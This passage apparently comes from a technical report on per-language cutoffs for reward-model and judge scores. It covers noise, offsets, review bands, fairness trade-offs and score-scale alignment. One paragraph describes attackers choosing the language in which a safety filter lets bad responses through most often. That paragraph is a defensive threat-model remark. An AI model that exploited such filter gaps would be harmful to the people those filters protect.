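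|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 50.0% | 50.0% | 8.0% | 12.8% |
| Good responses that pass | 84.1% | 76.0% | 15.9% | 24.0% |
| False-accept rate | 15.9% | 24.0% | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| Precision of the accepted set | 84.1% | 76.0% | 99.2% | 93.4% |

At a cutoff of 0, noise pushes as many good responses below the cutoff as it lifts bad ones above it. Overall acceptance rates are therefore the same in A and D, and an audit that compares only those rates would miss that D's speakers get half again as many bad responses as A's. Separate acceptance rates for good and bad responses would show the difference. So would pairwise accuracy, the chance that a random good response outscores a random bad one, which falls from 92.1 percent in A to 84.1 percent in D because of the noise.

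At a cutoff of 2, the acceptance rate is more than 50% higher in D than in A, which could be mistaken for an offset. Few responses in A score that high, so many of those that pass in D do so by chance. The false-accept rate in D is more than 12 times as high as in A.

Averaging four judge runs would lower the false-accept rate at a cutoff of 0 from 24.0 to 18.6 percent if all the noise came from variation between runs. It would not help if the noise came from unfamiliar text.

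Noise makes up a third of the variance in D in the example, which is somewhat more than Zhou and colleagues' data suggest. In their data, the share of within-language variance not common to all languages ranged from 10.8 percent for the Qwen-based reward model to 25.3 percent for Skywork-Gemma. These percentages are a rough guide to noise because they include real changes in quality caused by translation and leave out errors that affect an item in every language.

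### Lower bounds, review bands and shrinkage

A lower-bound rule accepts a response only if its score minus $k$ standard deviations of uncertainty reaches the cutoff:

$$s-k\,u\ge c$$

Developers use the same idea when training chatbots. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey of uncertainty in language models, lists the variance from Lou and colleagues' reward model as a penalty on the reward. The penalty discourages responses whose high score may be wrong.

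Suppose the uncertainty is 0 in A and 1 in D, and $k$ is 1. At a cutoff of 0, a response in D needs a raw score of 1 to pass. The false-accept rate in D falls from 24.0 to 7.9 percent, half the rate in A, but only 50 percent of good responses pass. With a $k$ of 0.41, D would have the same false-accept rate as A, and 66.1 percent of its good responses would pass, compared with 84.1 percent in A. No value of $k$ can make both rates in D match those in A, because subtracting a constant does not make the scores more accurate.

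If $u$ is the same for every response in a language, the lower-bound rule only sets a stricter cutoff for that language. The rule is more useful if $u$ varies within the language, because it then rejects responses with unreliable scores and keeps the others.

A review band sends responses with scores near the cutoff to human reviewers. With a band from −0.5 to 0.5, reviewers see 24.2 percent of responses in A and 21.7 percent in D. D, the noisier language, gets less review because noise spreads its scores out, leaving fewer near the cutoff. Of the automatic decisions, 8.8 percent are wrong in A and 18.4 percent are wrong in D.

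A developer can widen the review band where uncertainty is higher. A band from −1.12 to 1.12 in D lets through the same share of bad responses without review as the narrower band in A. But reviewers then see 46.7 percent of D's responses, almost twice the share in A, and qualified reviewers may be scarce in D's language. The reviewed responses also take longer to reach users.

Shrinkage moves a noisy score towards the average for its language. If $m$ is that average, $v$ the variance the scores would have without noise, and $u^2$ the variance of the noise, the adjusted score is

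$$m+\frac{v}{v+u^2}(s-m)$$

In D, $m$ is 0, $v$ is 2 and $u$ is 1, so the adjusted score is two thirds of the raw score. The table compares the rules at a cutoff of 0. Its figures for passing responses exclude any that reviewers later approve.

| Language and rule | Good responses that pass | Bad responses that pass | Sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, raw score | 84.1% | 15.9% | 0% |
| D, raw score | 76.0% | 24.0% | 0% |
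| D, lower bound with k = 1 | 50.0% | 7.9% | 0% |
| A, band of ±0.5 | 69.1% | 6.7% | 24.2% |
| D, band of ±0.5 | 63.8% | 14.4% | 21.7% |
| D, band of ±1.12 | 46.6% | 6.7% | 46.7% |
| D, shrinkage | 76.0% | 24.0% | 0% |

Shrinkage changes nothing in this case because the cutoff equals the language's average, and shrinking a score toward that average never moves it across. At a cutoff of 2, shrinkage requires a raw score of 3, as does the lower-bound rule with $k=1$. Precision rises from 93.4 to 97.1 percent, but the share of good responses that pass falls from 24.0 to 7.9 percent. At a cutoff of −2, the lower-bound rule raises the required raw score to −1, while shrinkage lowers it to −3. Shrinkage then lets through 92.1 percent of bad responses, up from 76.0 percent, which makes it a poor choice for a lenient safety filter.

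Shrinking an uncertain score also makes it depend on other responses in the same language. If most Hindi responses are poor, a good one with a noisy score loses points because of them. If a scorer already pulls uncertain scores towards the middle, shrinking them again would reject even more good responses at a strict cutoff.

### When abstaining widens the gap

A review band is a form of selective classification, in which a model makes a prediction only if its confidence is high enough and otherwise abstains. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested this on five datasets of photos, X-rays and text. Abstaining raised average accuracy on all five, but it helped the group with the lowest accuracy less than the others and sometimes lowered its accuracy.

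When a model that judged whether one sentence follows from another abstained on half of the cases, its accuracy rose from 65 to 75 percent in the worst group and from 77 to 95 percent in the second-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 points. When a model that classified hair colour in photos abstained, accuracy in the worst group fell, because its confident answers there were wrong more often than its less confident ones. On 448,000 online comments with toxicity labels, the dataset closest to moderation, accuracy in the worst group sometimes rose slightly and sometimes fell.

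Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which is the model's confidence in its prediction, counted as negative when the prediction is wrong. Each group in their data combines a true label with another attribute, as in toxic comments that mention Christianity. If a group's margins follow a bell curve, abstaining on low-confidence cases raises the group's accuracy if it was above 50 percent before any abstention, and lowers it if it was below.

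An offset can push a scorer's accuracy on bad responses in one language below 50 percent. In language B, where every score is 0.8 too high, a cutoff of 0 accepts 42.1 percent of bad responses. If reviewers handle all scores within 0.5 of the cutoff, errors still make up 38.8 percent of the automatic decisions on bad responses. In language A, the same review band lowers this share from 15.9 to 8.8 percent. With an offset of 1.2, roughly the gap between English and Ukrainian for Skywork-LLaMA, the band raises the share from 57.9 to 61.2 percent. The band is centered on a cutoff that ignores the offset, so the bad responses with the highest scores are accepted without review.

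Jones and colleagues also tried to reduce the problem by training with group distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the loss in the group where it is highest. Accuracy became more similar across groups, and abstaining then improved accuracy in the worst group too, although small gaps remained on two datasets. The method requires knowing which group each training example belongs to, which is often hard for other attributes but fairly easy for language.

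Later work on predictions about people mostly supports the warning. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that abstention can amplify disparities where uncertainty is highest for under-represented groups. In an experiment in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023), decision trees predicted employment, and abstention lowered the error rate on the remaining cases from 24.8 to 17.8 percent for women and from 20.0 to 12.0 percent for men. The gap between the groups therefore grew from 4.8 to 5.8 points. The gap in false negatives shrank from 1.3 to 0.3 points, so the effect of abstaining on fairness can depend on which error matters.

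The benchmark *FairlyUncertain* (2024) found that abstaining had an unpredictable effect on the imbalance in outcomes between groups, much as abstaining at random did. On an income prediction task, methods that never abstained did best on five of six fairness measures.

Some newer algorithms balance abstentions across groups. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) objects that researchers usually check the balance only for broad groups. Equal review rates for Hindi and English, for example, could hide a very high rate for Hindi questions about medicine. Equal review rates also do not ensure equal error rates, since D needs almost twice as much review as A to let through the same share of bad responses.

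### Checking the estimate in each language

All three rules depend on the accuracy of $u$. If the noise in D has a standard deviation of 1 but the scorer estimates it as 0.5, the lower-bound rule with $k=1$ and a cutoff of 0 accepts 14.4 percent of bad responses instead of 7.9 percent.

Underestimating uncertainty is a particular risk in unfamiliar languages. Ensemble members that share a language model can share its errors and agree on a wrong score for a Hindi response. A head that learned $\sigma$ only from English ratings was not trained on any errors in Hindi scores. Zhou and colleagues also cite earlier work, partly by the same researchers, which found that multilingual language models are poorly calibrated in some languages.

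For a scorer that predicts human ratings, a developer can check $u$ by collecting a few hundred rated responses in each language, subtracting the rating from each score, and dividing the difference by $u$. If the estimate of $u$ is good, the resulting values have a standard deviation of about 1. In the example with the underestimate, the standard deviation would be 2. With 200 responses, its standard error is about 5 percent, so an error this large would be obvious. The mean should be close to 0, and a clear departure from 0 indicates an offset.

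Which ratings to use for this check depends on how the uncertainty was estimated. An ensemble's $u$ leaves out disagreement among raters, so the developer should average several ratings per response. The $\sigma$ from a mean-variance head includes that disagreement, so single ratings are the better comparison.

Reward models trained on pairs of responses have no rating scale to compare with, so a developer can instead sort labelled responses by their uncertainty $u$ and count the wrong decisions at the cutoff. Among responses with similar scores, errors should be more common where $u$ is high. If they are not, choosing responses for review by $u$ is no better than choosing at random.

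Even a perfect estimate of uncertainty does not remove an offset, because $u$ does not show whether a score is too high or too low. If the scores in A and B are equally uncertain, a lower bound subtracts the same amount from both, and B's scores remain 0.8 higher. Averaging more runs makes the estimate of B's score more precise, but the score is still too high.

If a language's scores are already too low, the uncertainty penalty excludes even more good responses. With scores 0.8 lower than in language A, 57.9 percent of good responses reach a cutoff of 0, and subtracting an uncertainty of 0.5 lowers this to 38.2 percent. URM-LLaMA's predicted variance is loosely associated with higher scores across languages, so subtracting a multiple of $u$ might reduce some offsets, but the penalty would be too large for some languages and too small for others.

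## Choosing what the threshold should hold equal across languages

If a scorer puts English and Hindi on different scales, the developer can set a separate cutoff for each language, but has to decide what the cutoffs should make equal, such as the share of responses that pass or the share of bad responses that pass. One pair of cutoffs can equalise all such measures if the responses are equally good and the scorer is equally accurate in both languages. If Hindi responses are worse on average, no pair can, and the developer has to choose which measure to equalise.

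### Four possible aims

In the formulas below, $S$ is the score, $t_\ell$ is the cutoff in language $\ell$, and $G$ is 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one. Each aim requires one quantity to be the same in every language.

| Aim | Quantity to hold equal |
|---|---|
| Equal acceptance rate | $P(S\ge t_\ell\mid \ell)$ |
| Equal false-accept rate | $P(S\ge t_\ell\mid G=0,\ \ell)$ |
| Equal precision of the accepted set | $P(G=1\mid S\ge t_\ell,\ \ell)$ |
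| Same minimum probability of being good | $P(G=1\mid S=t_\ell,\ \ell)$ |

Precision is an average over all accepted responses, including those far above the cutoff, while the minimum probability concerns only responses exactly at the cutoff. *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022) uses the term "marginal outcome fairness" for holding the minimum probability equal.

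An equal acceptance rate suits a team that wants to filter training data without changing the mix of languages. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, notes that an equal rate also suits hiring and admissions, where the law may require equal proportions, but is hard to justify for predicting crime. Precision matters to people who use the accepted responses as a set, for example as training data in which they can tolerate 5 percent bad examples.

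An equal false-accept rate gives bad responses the same chance of passing in every language, however common they are. Nemecek and colleagues' per-language cutoffs for watermark detection similarly give honest writers in every language about the same risk of a false accusation. Requiring the same minimum probability in every language suits a system that accepts responses one at a time, because every response then has to meet the same standard.

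### From costs to a cutoff

The minimum probability can be derived from the costs of the two possible errors. Suppose that a response has a probability $p$ of being good, that accepting a bad response costs $C_{FA}$, and that rejecting a good one costs $C_{FR}$. The expected cost is $(1-p)\,C_{FA}$ for accepting the response and $p\,C_{FR}$ for rejecting it, so accepting is cheaper if

$$p>\frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA}+C_{FR}}$$

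If a false accept is four times as bad as a false reject, the cutoff is a 0.8 probability that the response is good. Of five responses with exactly that probability, four are good and one is bad on average, so accepting all five is as bad as rejecting them all. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) derives a more general formula that also counts the benefits of correct decisions.

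Only the ratio of the costs matters. Sarmah and colleagues suggest asking the people responsible about hypothetical trade-offs. A suitable question would be how many good answers they would give up to stop one bad one. Conversely, a cutoff of $t$ on calibrated probabilities implies a cost ratio of $t/(1-t)$. A cutoff of 0.5 makes sense only if the two errors are equally bad, and 0.95 implies that a false accept is 19 times as bad as a false reject.

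The formula does not include language, so one probability cutoff minimises the expected cost in every language if the costs are the same across languages and the probabilities are accurate. Getting accurate probabilities requires labelled responses in each language. The raw-score cutoffs still differ. In the earlier example, an 80 percent chance of being good corresponds to a score of 0.69 in language A and 1.49 in language B.

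A shared raw-score cutoff may be less fair than separate ones, even though separate cutoffs can look like a double standard. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In data from Broward County, Florida, women with a score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5. With a single cutoff of 6, a judge would jail some women who posed no more risk than men who went free.

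### The same scale with different base rates

Even two languages with identical score scales need different raw cutoffs if their base rates differ. The table uses language A's scale, where good responses average +1, bad ones average −1 and each group has a standard deviation of 1. At a base rate of $\pi$, the probability of being good reaches 0.8 at a score of

$$s=\tfrac12\ln\frac{4(1-\pi)}{\pi}$$

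| Base rate | Score at 80% probability | Good responses that pass | False-accept rate | Acceptance rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.27 | 76.7% | 10.2% | 56.8% | 94.6% |
| 50% | 0.69 | 62.1% | 4.5% | 33.3% | 93.2% |
| 30% | 1.12 | 45.4% | 1.7% | 14.8% | 91.9% |

The cutoffs differ because a response with a given score is less likely to be good in a language with a lower base rate of good responses. Holding every response to the same standard therefore leads to very different false-accept rates across languages.

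Suppose the developer pursues each of the other aims by matching the other two languages to the one with a base rate of 50 percent. The table below gives the weighted error count per 1,000 responses, with each false accept counted as 4 and each false reject as 1. In each cell, the first figure is for the language with a base rate of 70 percent and the second is for the language with a base rate of 30 percent.

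| Aim | Score cutoffs | Lowest probability accepted | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum probability of 80% | 0.27 and 1.12 | 80% and 80% | 285 and 212 |
| Precision of 93.2% | 0.08 and 1.23 | 73% and 84% | 293 and 213 |
| False-accept rate of 4.5% | 0.69 and 0.69 | 90% and 63% | 320 and 240 |
| Acceptance rate of 33.3% | 1.08 and 0.13 | 95% and 36% | 395 and 420 |

Equal precision gives a loss barely above the minimum here, and an equal false-accept rate gives a loss 12 to 13 percent above it. An equal acceptance rate is much worse. It rejects some responses that have a 94 percent chance of being good in the language with many good responses, and accepts some that are probably bad in the other language.

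### Why the aims conflict

Chouldechova derives an identity that links the error rates. Applied to accepting responses, it says that if $\pi$ is the base rate, $q$ the precision and $T$ the share of good responses that pass, the false-accept rate $F$ is

$$F=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{1-q}{q}\cdot T$$

This follows because, out of $N$ responses, $N\pi T$ good ones and $N(1-\pi)F$ bad ones pass, and the ratio of good to bad responses that pass must be $q/(1-q)$.

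If two languages have the same $q$ and $T$, their false-accept rates are proportional to $\pi/(1-\pi)$. That ratio is 2.33 at a base rate of 70 percent and 0.43 at 30 percent, so the false-accept rate is 5.4 times as high in the language with the 70 percent base rate. No scorer or choice of cutoffs can avoid this unless it accepts no bad responses or no good ones.

Chouldechova used the identity to explain a dispute about COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica had reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that people rated high-risk reoffended at similar rates in both groups. Both claims were true, which was possible because 51 percent of the Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39 percent of the white ones. If the ratings had been equally precise and had caught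 the same share of reoffenders in each group, those base rates alone would have made the false-positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related result that does not depend on a cutoff. Applied to responses in two languages, the result is that three conditions can all hold only if the base rates are equal or the prediction is perfect: the probabilities are calibrated in each language, good responses have the same average probability in both languages, and bad responses have the same average probability in both languages.

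A short calculation shows why. The average calibrated probability in a language equals its base rate. If good responses average $g$ and bad ones average $b$, then $\pi=\pi g+(1-\pi)b$, and therefore

$$\frac{b}{1-g}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

If $g$ and $b$ are the same in both languages, the left side is too, so the base rates must be equal unless prediction is perfect ($g=1$ and $b=0$). If good responses average 0.8 in both languages, bad responses must average 0.47 in a language with a base rate of 70 percent and 0.09 in one with a base rate of 30 percent.

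More data would not remove the conflict, because the theorem already assumes that the scorer has the correct probability for every combination of features. The theorem also doesn't depend on bell-shaped scores or a particular type of model. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that the three conditions can nearly hold only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The conflict may therefore be minor when languages have similar base rates. For example, if two languages with base rates of 52 and 48 percent had equal precision and passed the same share of good responses, one false-accept rate would be only 17 percent higher than the other.

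### The case for a single risk cutoff

Kleinberg and colleagues do not say which condition to give up, but Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that equal error rates are the wrong aim. An error rate averages over all cases, including clear ones that any reasonable cutoff would decide the same way, so it can differ between groups even if every borderline case gets the same treatment. This problem, which they call infra-marginality, explains why the false-accept rates above range from 1.7 to 10.2 percent under one standard.

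Corbett-Davies and Goel use the Broward County data to illustrate a drawback of equalising error rates. They suppose that the best policy is to detain defendants whose risk of committing a violent crime is at least 25 percent. Equalising false-positive rates would change this cutoff to 17 percent for one racial group and 31 percent for the other. Corbett-Davies and Goel assign the 17 percent cutoff to Black defendants, but this appears to be a slip, because Black defendants had the higher false-positive rate and lowering it requires a higher cutoff. Corbett-Davies and Goel also later call the cutoff for white defendants too strict. Either way, a judge would detain some people with a 20 percent risk and release others with a 30 percent risk.

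*Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) uses the single cutoff as a benchmark and measures how far actual decisions depart from it. In the example with three base rates, equalising the false-accept rates changes the decision for 12 percent of responses in the language with a 70 percent base rate and 7 percent in the language with a 30 percent base rate.

Requiring equal error rates can also favor a less accurate scorer. Corbett-Davies and Goel deliberately made risk estimates for Black defendants less accurate by giving high-risk and low-risk people the same average score. The false-positive rate fell to the white defendants' level only when the estimates were barely better than chance. In the longer version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) claim that formal fairness definitions typically lead to strongly Pareto dominated policies,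 meaning that another policy would do better on every goal at stake.

The argument for a single cutoff assumes that a given error is equally harmful for everyone, and Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that differences in harm can justify different cutoffs. Blocking a good medical answer may do more harm in a language with few other sources of medical advice. If a false accept is only twice as harmful as a false reject in that language, the cutoff should be 0.67 instead of 0.8.

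Deliberate attacks are a stronger reason to depart from a single cutoff, because someone who wants instructions for making a weapon can choose the language. With a minimum probability of 80 percent, a bad response passes 10.2 percent of the time in a language where 70 percent of responses are good, and 1.7 percent of the time where 30 percent are good. An attacker would succeed six times as often in the first language. As attackers moved there, its share of good responses would fall, and the calibrated probabilities would become too high. Setting the same false-accept rate in every language removes this reason to switch.

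### When the labels are biased

Calibration matches probabilities to labels, which can be wrong. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this label bias and consider it perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning. In their example, US police are more likely to arrest minorities than white people for the same drug offences, so a model trained on arrests overstates the risk that minorities pose.

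Strict annotators could have a similar effect in one language. If they mark a fifth of good Hindi responses as bad, a response with a true probability $p$ of being good gets a calibrated probability of $0.8p$, so only responses certain to be good can pass a cutoff of 0.8. Lenient annotators who mark a fifth of bad responses as good would distort the cutoff less, because the calibrated probability would be $0.2+0.8p$ and responses with a true probability of 0.75 or more would pass. In both cases, the probabilities would look perfectly calibrated on a new sample labelled by the same annotators.

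Label bias is not a reason to choose equal false-accept rates or equal precision, because measuring those requires labels too. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest predicting outcomes that are less prone to bias, such as arrests for violent crime instead of drug crime. The equivalent for responses is to ask annotators specific questions, such as whether a medical answer gives the wrong dose, instead of an overall verdict. Having bilingual annotators label the same responses in both languages would also help reveal differences in standards between the languages.

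### When the scorer is less informative in one language

A calibrated scorer can still disadvantage one group if it has less information about that group. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that estimates the risk of default from an applicant's zip code alone. The estimates can be calibrated for every group, yet the bank refuses loans to creditworthy people who live in poor areas.

The effect can be large, as in language D from the previous section, which has the same average scores as A but more noise. With a base rate of 50 percent, a response in D needs a score of 1.39 to have an 80 percent chance of being good. The false-accept rate is then 4.6 percent, almost the same as in A, but only 39.2 percent of good responses pass, compared with 62.1 percent in A.

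In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a similar burden in commercial systems from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity. Each system sorted 1,000 requests to a digital assistant into 59 categories, in 51 languages. The rule was to act on an answer if its probability was at least 0.9 and otherwise pass the request to a person. These probabilities are about categories, not the quality of a response, but the cutoff works the same way.

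With OpenAI's system, the rule automatically handled 59 percent of English requests, 36 percent of Swahili requests and 27 percent of Javanese requests. Lower accuracy is only part of the reason, because even among requests that the system classified correctly, the rule handled 72 percent in English and 51 percent in Swahili. A standard measure of calibration error showed no significant difference between English and any other language for this system, so a developer who checked only calibration would have missed the gap.

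In an exploratory analysis, Yao and colleagues gave each language its own cutoff, chosen so that 5 percent of the automatic decisions would be wrong, which holds precision equal at 95 percent. The share of English requests handled automatically was still 17 to 19 percentage points above the average of the other languages. Translating the requests into English first narrowed the gap to 7 to 14 points, and the other languages clearly improved on two of the three systems.

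Most of the requests had been translated from English originals, which might have favoured English. But when the team used requests written by native speakers of 16 African languages, the rule still handled the English translations more often. Among requests classified correctly in both versions, the difference was 25 to 33 points.

Lowering the cutoff in D cannot make up for missing information. Accepting 62.1 percent of the good responses in D, as in A, would raise D's false-accept rate from 4.6 to 13.4 percent.

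### Parallel items and live traffic

Requiring equal acceptance rates across languages forces errors when base rates differ, but it is the right test on parallel items. If the translations are sound, as Zhou and colleagues assumed, the base rates are equal, so the impossibility results do not apply and an ideal scorer accepts the same share of responses in every language. The test should still compare acceptance rates separately for good and bad responses, because noise can change both without changing the overall rate.

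In live traffic, a chatbot may write worse answers in Yoruba than in English, and a good filter should then accept a smaller share of the Yoruba answers. A common test for discrimination in US hiring, the four-fifths rule, flags any group whose selection rate is below 80 percent of the highest group's. Nemecek and colleagues apply the rule to the share of watermarked texts that a detector catches. This is reasonable because a detector should ideally catch all of them in every language. But the rule could raise a false alarm if applied to live acceptance rates. In the example with three base rates, the acceptance rate at a base rate of 30 percent is about a quarter of the rate at 70 percent, even though every response has to meet the same standard.

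Similar acceptance rates can also hide poor decisions. Yao and colleagues tested a small open model on a different task, judging how one sentence relates to another. Its answers cleared the cutoff in 71 to 83 percent of cases in every language, but as many as 34 percent of the answers that cleared it were wrong.

To separate the effect of the base rate from that of the scorer, a developer can label a sample of live responses and work out what each language's acceptance rate would be at a common base rate $\pi^*$:

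$$\pi^*T_\ell+(1-\pi^*)F_\ell$$

Here $T_\ell$ and $F_\ell$ are the shares of good and bad responses that pass in language $\ell$. With language A's scale and a raw cutoff of 0.69, the acceptance rate is 44.8 percent at a base rate of 70 percent and 21.8 percent at a base rate of 30 percent. At a common base rate of 50 percent, both acceptance rates become 33.3 percent, so the difference comes from the base rates, not the scorer. Yao and colleagues made this adjustment with a common accuracy of 75 percent, and English still led the average of the other languages by 7 to 9 points.

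### Matching the aim to the use

Because an equal value for one rate usually leaves others unequal, the last column lists a figure to monitor alongside the main aim.

| Use | What to hold equal | Reason | Also monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting chatbot answers or translations one at a time | Minimum probability of being good | Lowest expected cost if errors are equally costly in every language | Share of good responses that pass |
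| Safety filter that people try to defeat | False-accept rate | Attackers can choose the language | Share of good responses blocked |
| Detector that can lead to accusations | Share of innocent texts flagged | Equal risk of a false accusation | Share of true cases caught |
| Training data with a quality requirement | Precision of the accepted set | The model learns from the whole set | Each language's share of the data |
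| Training data with a fixed mix of languages | Acceptance rate | Filtering leaves the mix unchanged | Precision in each language |
| Audit on parallel items | Acceptance rates of good and bad responses, as a test | The content is the same in every language | Translation quality |

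## Aligning score scales without quality labels

Rating a few hundred responses in each of 23 languages is expensive, and for some languages a developer may not find enough qualified raters. Several cheaper methods align the scales using only the scores. Each depends on an assumption about how good the responses in each language are, which the developer cannot check from the scores alone.

### Four conversions

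In the table, $s$ is a raw score in language $\ell$. Scores in that language have mean $m_\ell$ and standard deviation $d_\ell$, and $F_\ell(s)$ is the share of them at or below $s$. $m$, $d$ and $F$ are the same quantities for the reference scale, such as English or the average of all languages.

| Method | Converted score | Assumption | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the mean | $s-(m_\ell-m)$ | Average quality is equal, and scales differ only by a constant | Responses in one language are better, or the spreads differ |
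| Standardising | $m+\frac{d}{d_\ell}(s-m_\ell)$ | Average and spread of quality are equal | Base rates differ, or one language has noisier scores |
| Matching quantiles | $F^{-1}(F_\ell(s))$ | The whole distribution of quality is equal | Base rates differ, or few scores lie near the cutoff |
| Linking through parallel items | Any of the above, with $m$, $d$ and $F$ taken from translated items | Translation preserves quality, and the items resemble real traffic | Translation changes quality, or the offset depends on the type of prompt |

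Each conversion has the same effect as keeping the raw scores and giving each language its own cutoff. For example, subtracting 0.8 from all scores in language B and then applying a cutoff of 0 is the same as applying a cutoff of 0.8 to B's raw scores.

Subtracting the mean corrects language B but not language C. Every score in C is twice the corresponding score in A, and both languages average 0, so subtracting the mean changes neither. Standardising does correct C. The standard deviation of all scores is 1.41 in A and 2.83 in C, so the formula halves C's scores and puts them exactly on A's scale.

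A wide spread can also come from noise, as in language D. Its scores have a standard deviation of 1.73, so standardising shrinks them by about a fifth. A and D then both accept 8.0 percent of responses at a cutoff of 2, but the false-accept rate is still higher in D (0.7 percent) than in A (0.1 percent), because rescaling a noisy score does not make it more accurate.

Quantile matching is the most flexible conversion because it can correct any distortion that keeps scores in order, including clusters near 0 and 1. But it also accepts the same share of responses in every language at every cutoff, even when the share of good responses differs. Suppose two languages share A's scale, but 70 percent of responses are good in one and 30 percent in the other. If the developer matches both to a language where 50 percent are good and accepts the top half, 96 percent of the accepted responses are good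 in the first language and 56 percent in the second.

Quantile matching needs more data than the other conversions, especially at strict cutoffs. With 100 responses, the cutoff that passes the top 5 percent depends on only five or six of them. Whole-number ratings can also make an exact match impossible. If a judge gives the top rating to 30 percent of English responses and 45 percent of Hindi ones, no cutoff passes exactly 30 percent in Hindi. The developer would have to break ties at random or average several ratings of each response.

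### One gap, two explanations

Suppose scores in live traffic average 0.8 higher in one language than in another. Languages A and B would produce this gap if their responses were equally good, because their scales are offset by 0.8. Two languages with identical scales would also produce it if 70 percent of responses were good in one and 30 percent in the other. With good responses scoring 1 on average and bad ones −1, the overall averages would be $0.7-0.3=0.4$ and $0.3-0.7=-0.4$.

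The table shows what happens at a cutoff of 0 if the developer subtracts 0.8 from every score in the higher-scoring language.

| Cause of the gap | Responses | Lower-scoring language | Higher-scoring language, raw | Higher-scoring language, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset of 0.8 | Good ones that pass | 84.1% | 96.4% | 84.1% |
| | Bad ones that pass | 15.9% | 42.1% | 15.9% |
| Base rates of 70% and 30% | Good ones that pass | 84.1% | 84.1% | 57.9% |
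| | Bad ones that pass | 15.9% | 15.9% | 3.6% |

The correction is perfect if scores differ between languages because of an offset. If they differ because one language has a higher base rate of good responses, the correction creates an unfair difference where none existed, and speakers of that language lose more than a quarter of their good responses.

More traffic would make the estimate of the gap more precise but would not reveal its cause. The spreads don't reveal it either, because they are equal in the two languages under both explanations. In this simplified example, different base rates would skew the two distributions in opposite directions. A developer could use the skew to identify the cause only if they already knew that the scores for good and bad responses each follow a bell curve, and real scores often don't.

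Two languages can have the same average score even when their score scales differ. If language B has an offset of 0.8 and a base rate of 30 percent, while A has a base rate of 70 percent, both average 0.4. Comparing the averages would reveal no problem, although 42.1 percent of bad responses pass in B and 15.9 percent in A. This combination is quite plausible for a chatbot that writes worse answers in a less familiar language, if its scorer also gives answers of the same quality higher scores in that language.

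Acceptance rates can also differ widely within English. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose raw cutoffs that kept 30 percent of the responses in one half of HelpSteer, a set of rated English responses. The same cutoffs kept 26 to 35 percent of the other half. For five of six reward models, the cutoffs kept 46 to 60 percent of the responses in HelpSteer2, a successor dataset.

### When the mean contains information about quality

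In the experiment described earlier, the same researchers grouped scores by prompt instead of by language. Subtracting each prompt's average score, estimated from separate reference responses, lowered the human ratings of the selected responses for all six reward models.

The largest loss was for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, where the subtraction replaced half of the selected responses. Those that entered the selection had an average rating of 2.65 on the scale from 0 to 4, and those that left had 3.31. The loss is the share replaced times the difference in rating:

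$$0.50\times(2.65-3.31)=-0.33$$

Some prompts had high average scores partly because they had received better answers. Subtracting the averages replaced some of these answers in the selection with weaker answers to other prompts. Two recent LLM judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, also selected worse responses after the subtraction, by 0.10 and 0.22 points. On a test that automatically checks whether responses follow instructions, the share of selected responses that passed fell by 6 to 11 percentage points across the six reward models.

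A training experiment supports the same explanation. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fine-tuned small Qwen3 models on groups of four rated responses per prompt. All versions learned how the ratings differed within a prompt. One also learned each prompt's average rating, another learned averages shuffled between prompts, and a third learned no averages. At 1.7 billion parameters, the version with correct averages selected responses rated 0.11 points higher than those selected by the version with shuffled averages and 0.12 higher than those selected by the version with none. The version without averages had slightly better pairwise accuracy, 76.1 against 75.3 percent, so a developer who went by that measure would have chosen a worse model for selecting responses.

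A language's average score, like a prompt's, can combine an offset with real quality, and subtracting the average removes both. The size of the loss for prompts does not carry over to languages. Differences between prompts made up 26 percent of the variance in HelpSteer's human ratings, and the share for languages could be much smaller. Each prompt's average also came from only 12 reference responses, while a language's average can come from thousands.

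The choice of reference responses matters in both settings. A developer might have a chatbot answer the same questions in Hindi and English and treat the difference in average score as the offset. If the chatbot writes worse Hindi, subtracting this offset would hide the weakness. The training result suggests that comparable ratings in every language could train a reward model to keep real differences in quality and drop offsets, but the experiment did not test this. Such ratings are also quality labels, which this approach is meant to avoid.

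### Linking through parallel items

Exam boards face a similar ambiguity when one version of an exam has a higher average score than another. That version may be easier, or the students who took it may be better. If the same students take both versions, the difference must come from the exams. Test developers then convert scores from one version to the other, a process they call equating.

Parallel items apply this design to scorers, with responses in place of students and languages in place of exams. If the translations are sound, each response has the same quality in every language. Average scores on these items then differ by 0.8 if an offset causes the gap in live traffic, and by 0 if different base rates cause it. The developer estimates the conversion from the parallel items and applies it to live traffic, where base rates can differ between languages without affecting the estimate.

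Suppose that parallel items average 1.0 in English with a standard deviation of 2.0, and 2.2 in Hindi with a standard deviation of 1.6. A Hindi score of 3.0 is half a standard deviation above the Hindi mean, so it corresponds to 2.0 in English:

$$1.0+\frac{2.0}{1.6}(3.0-2.2)=2.0$$

An English cutoff of 2.0 therefore becomes 3.0 in Hindi. Subtracting only the difference in means would give 3.2, which is too strict.

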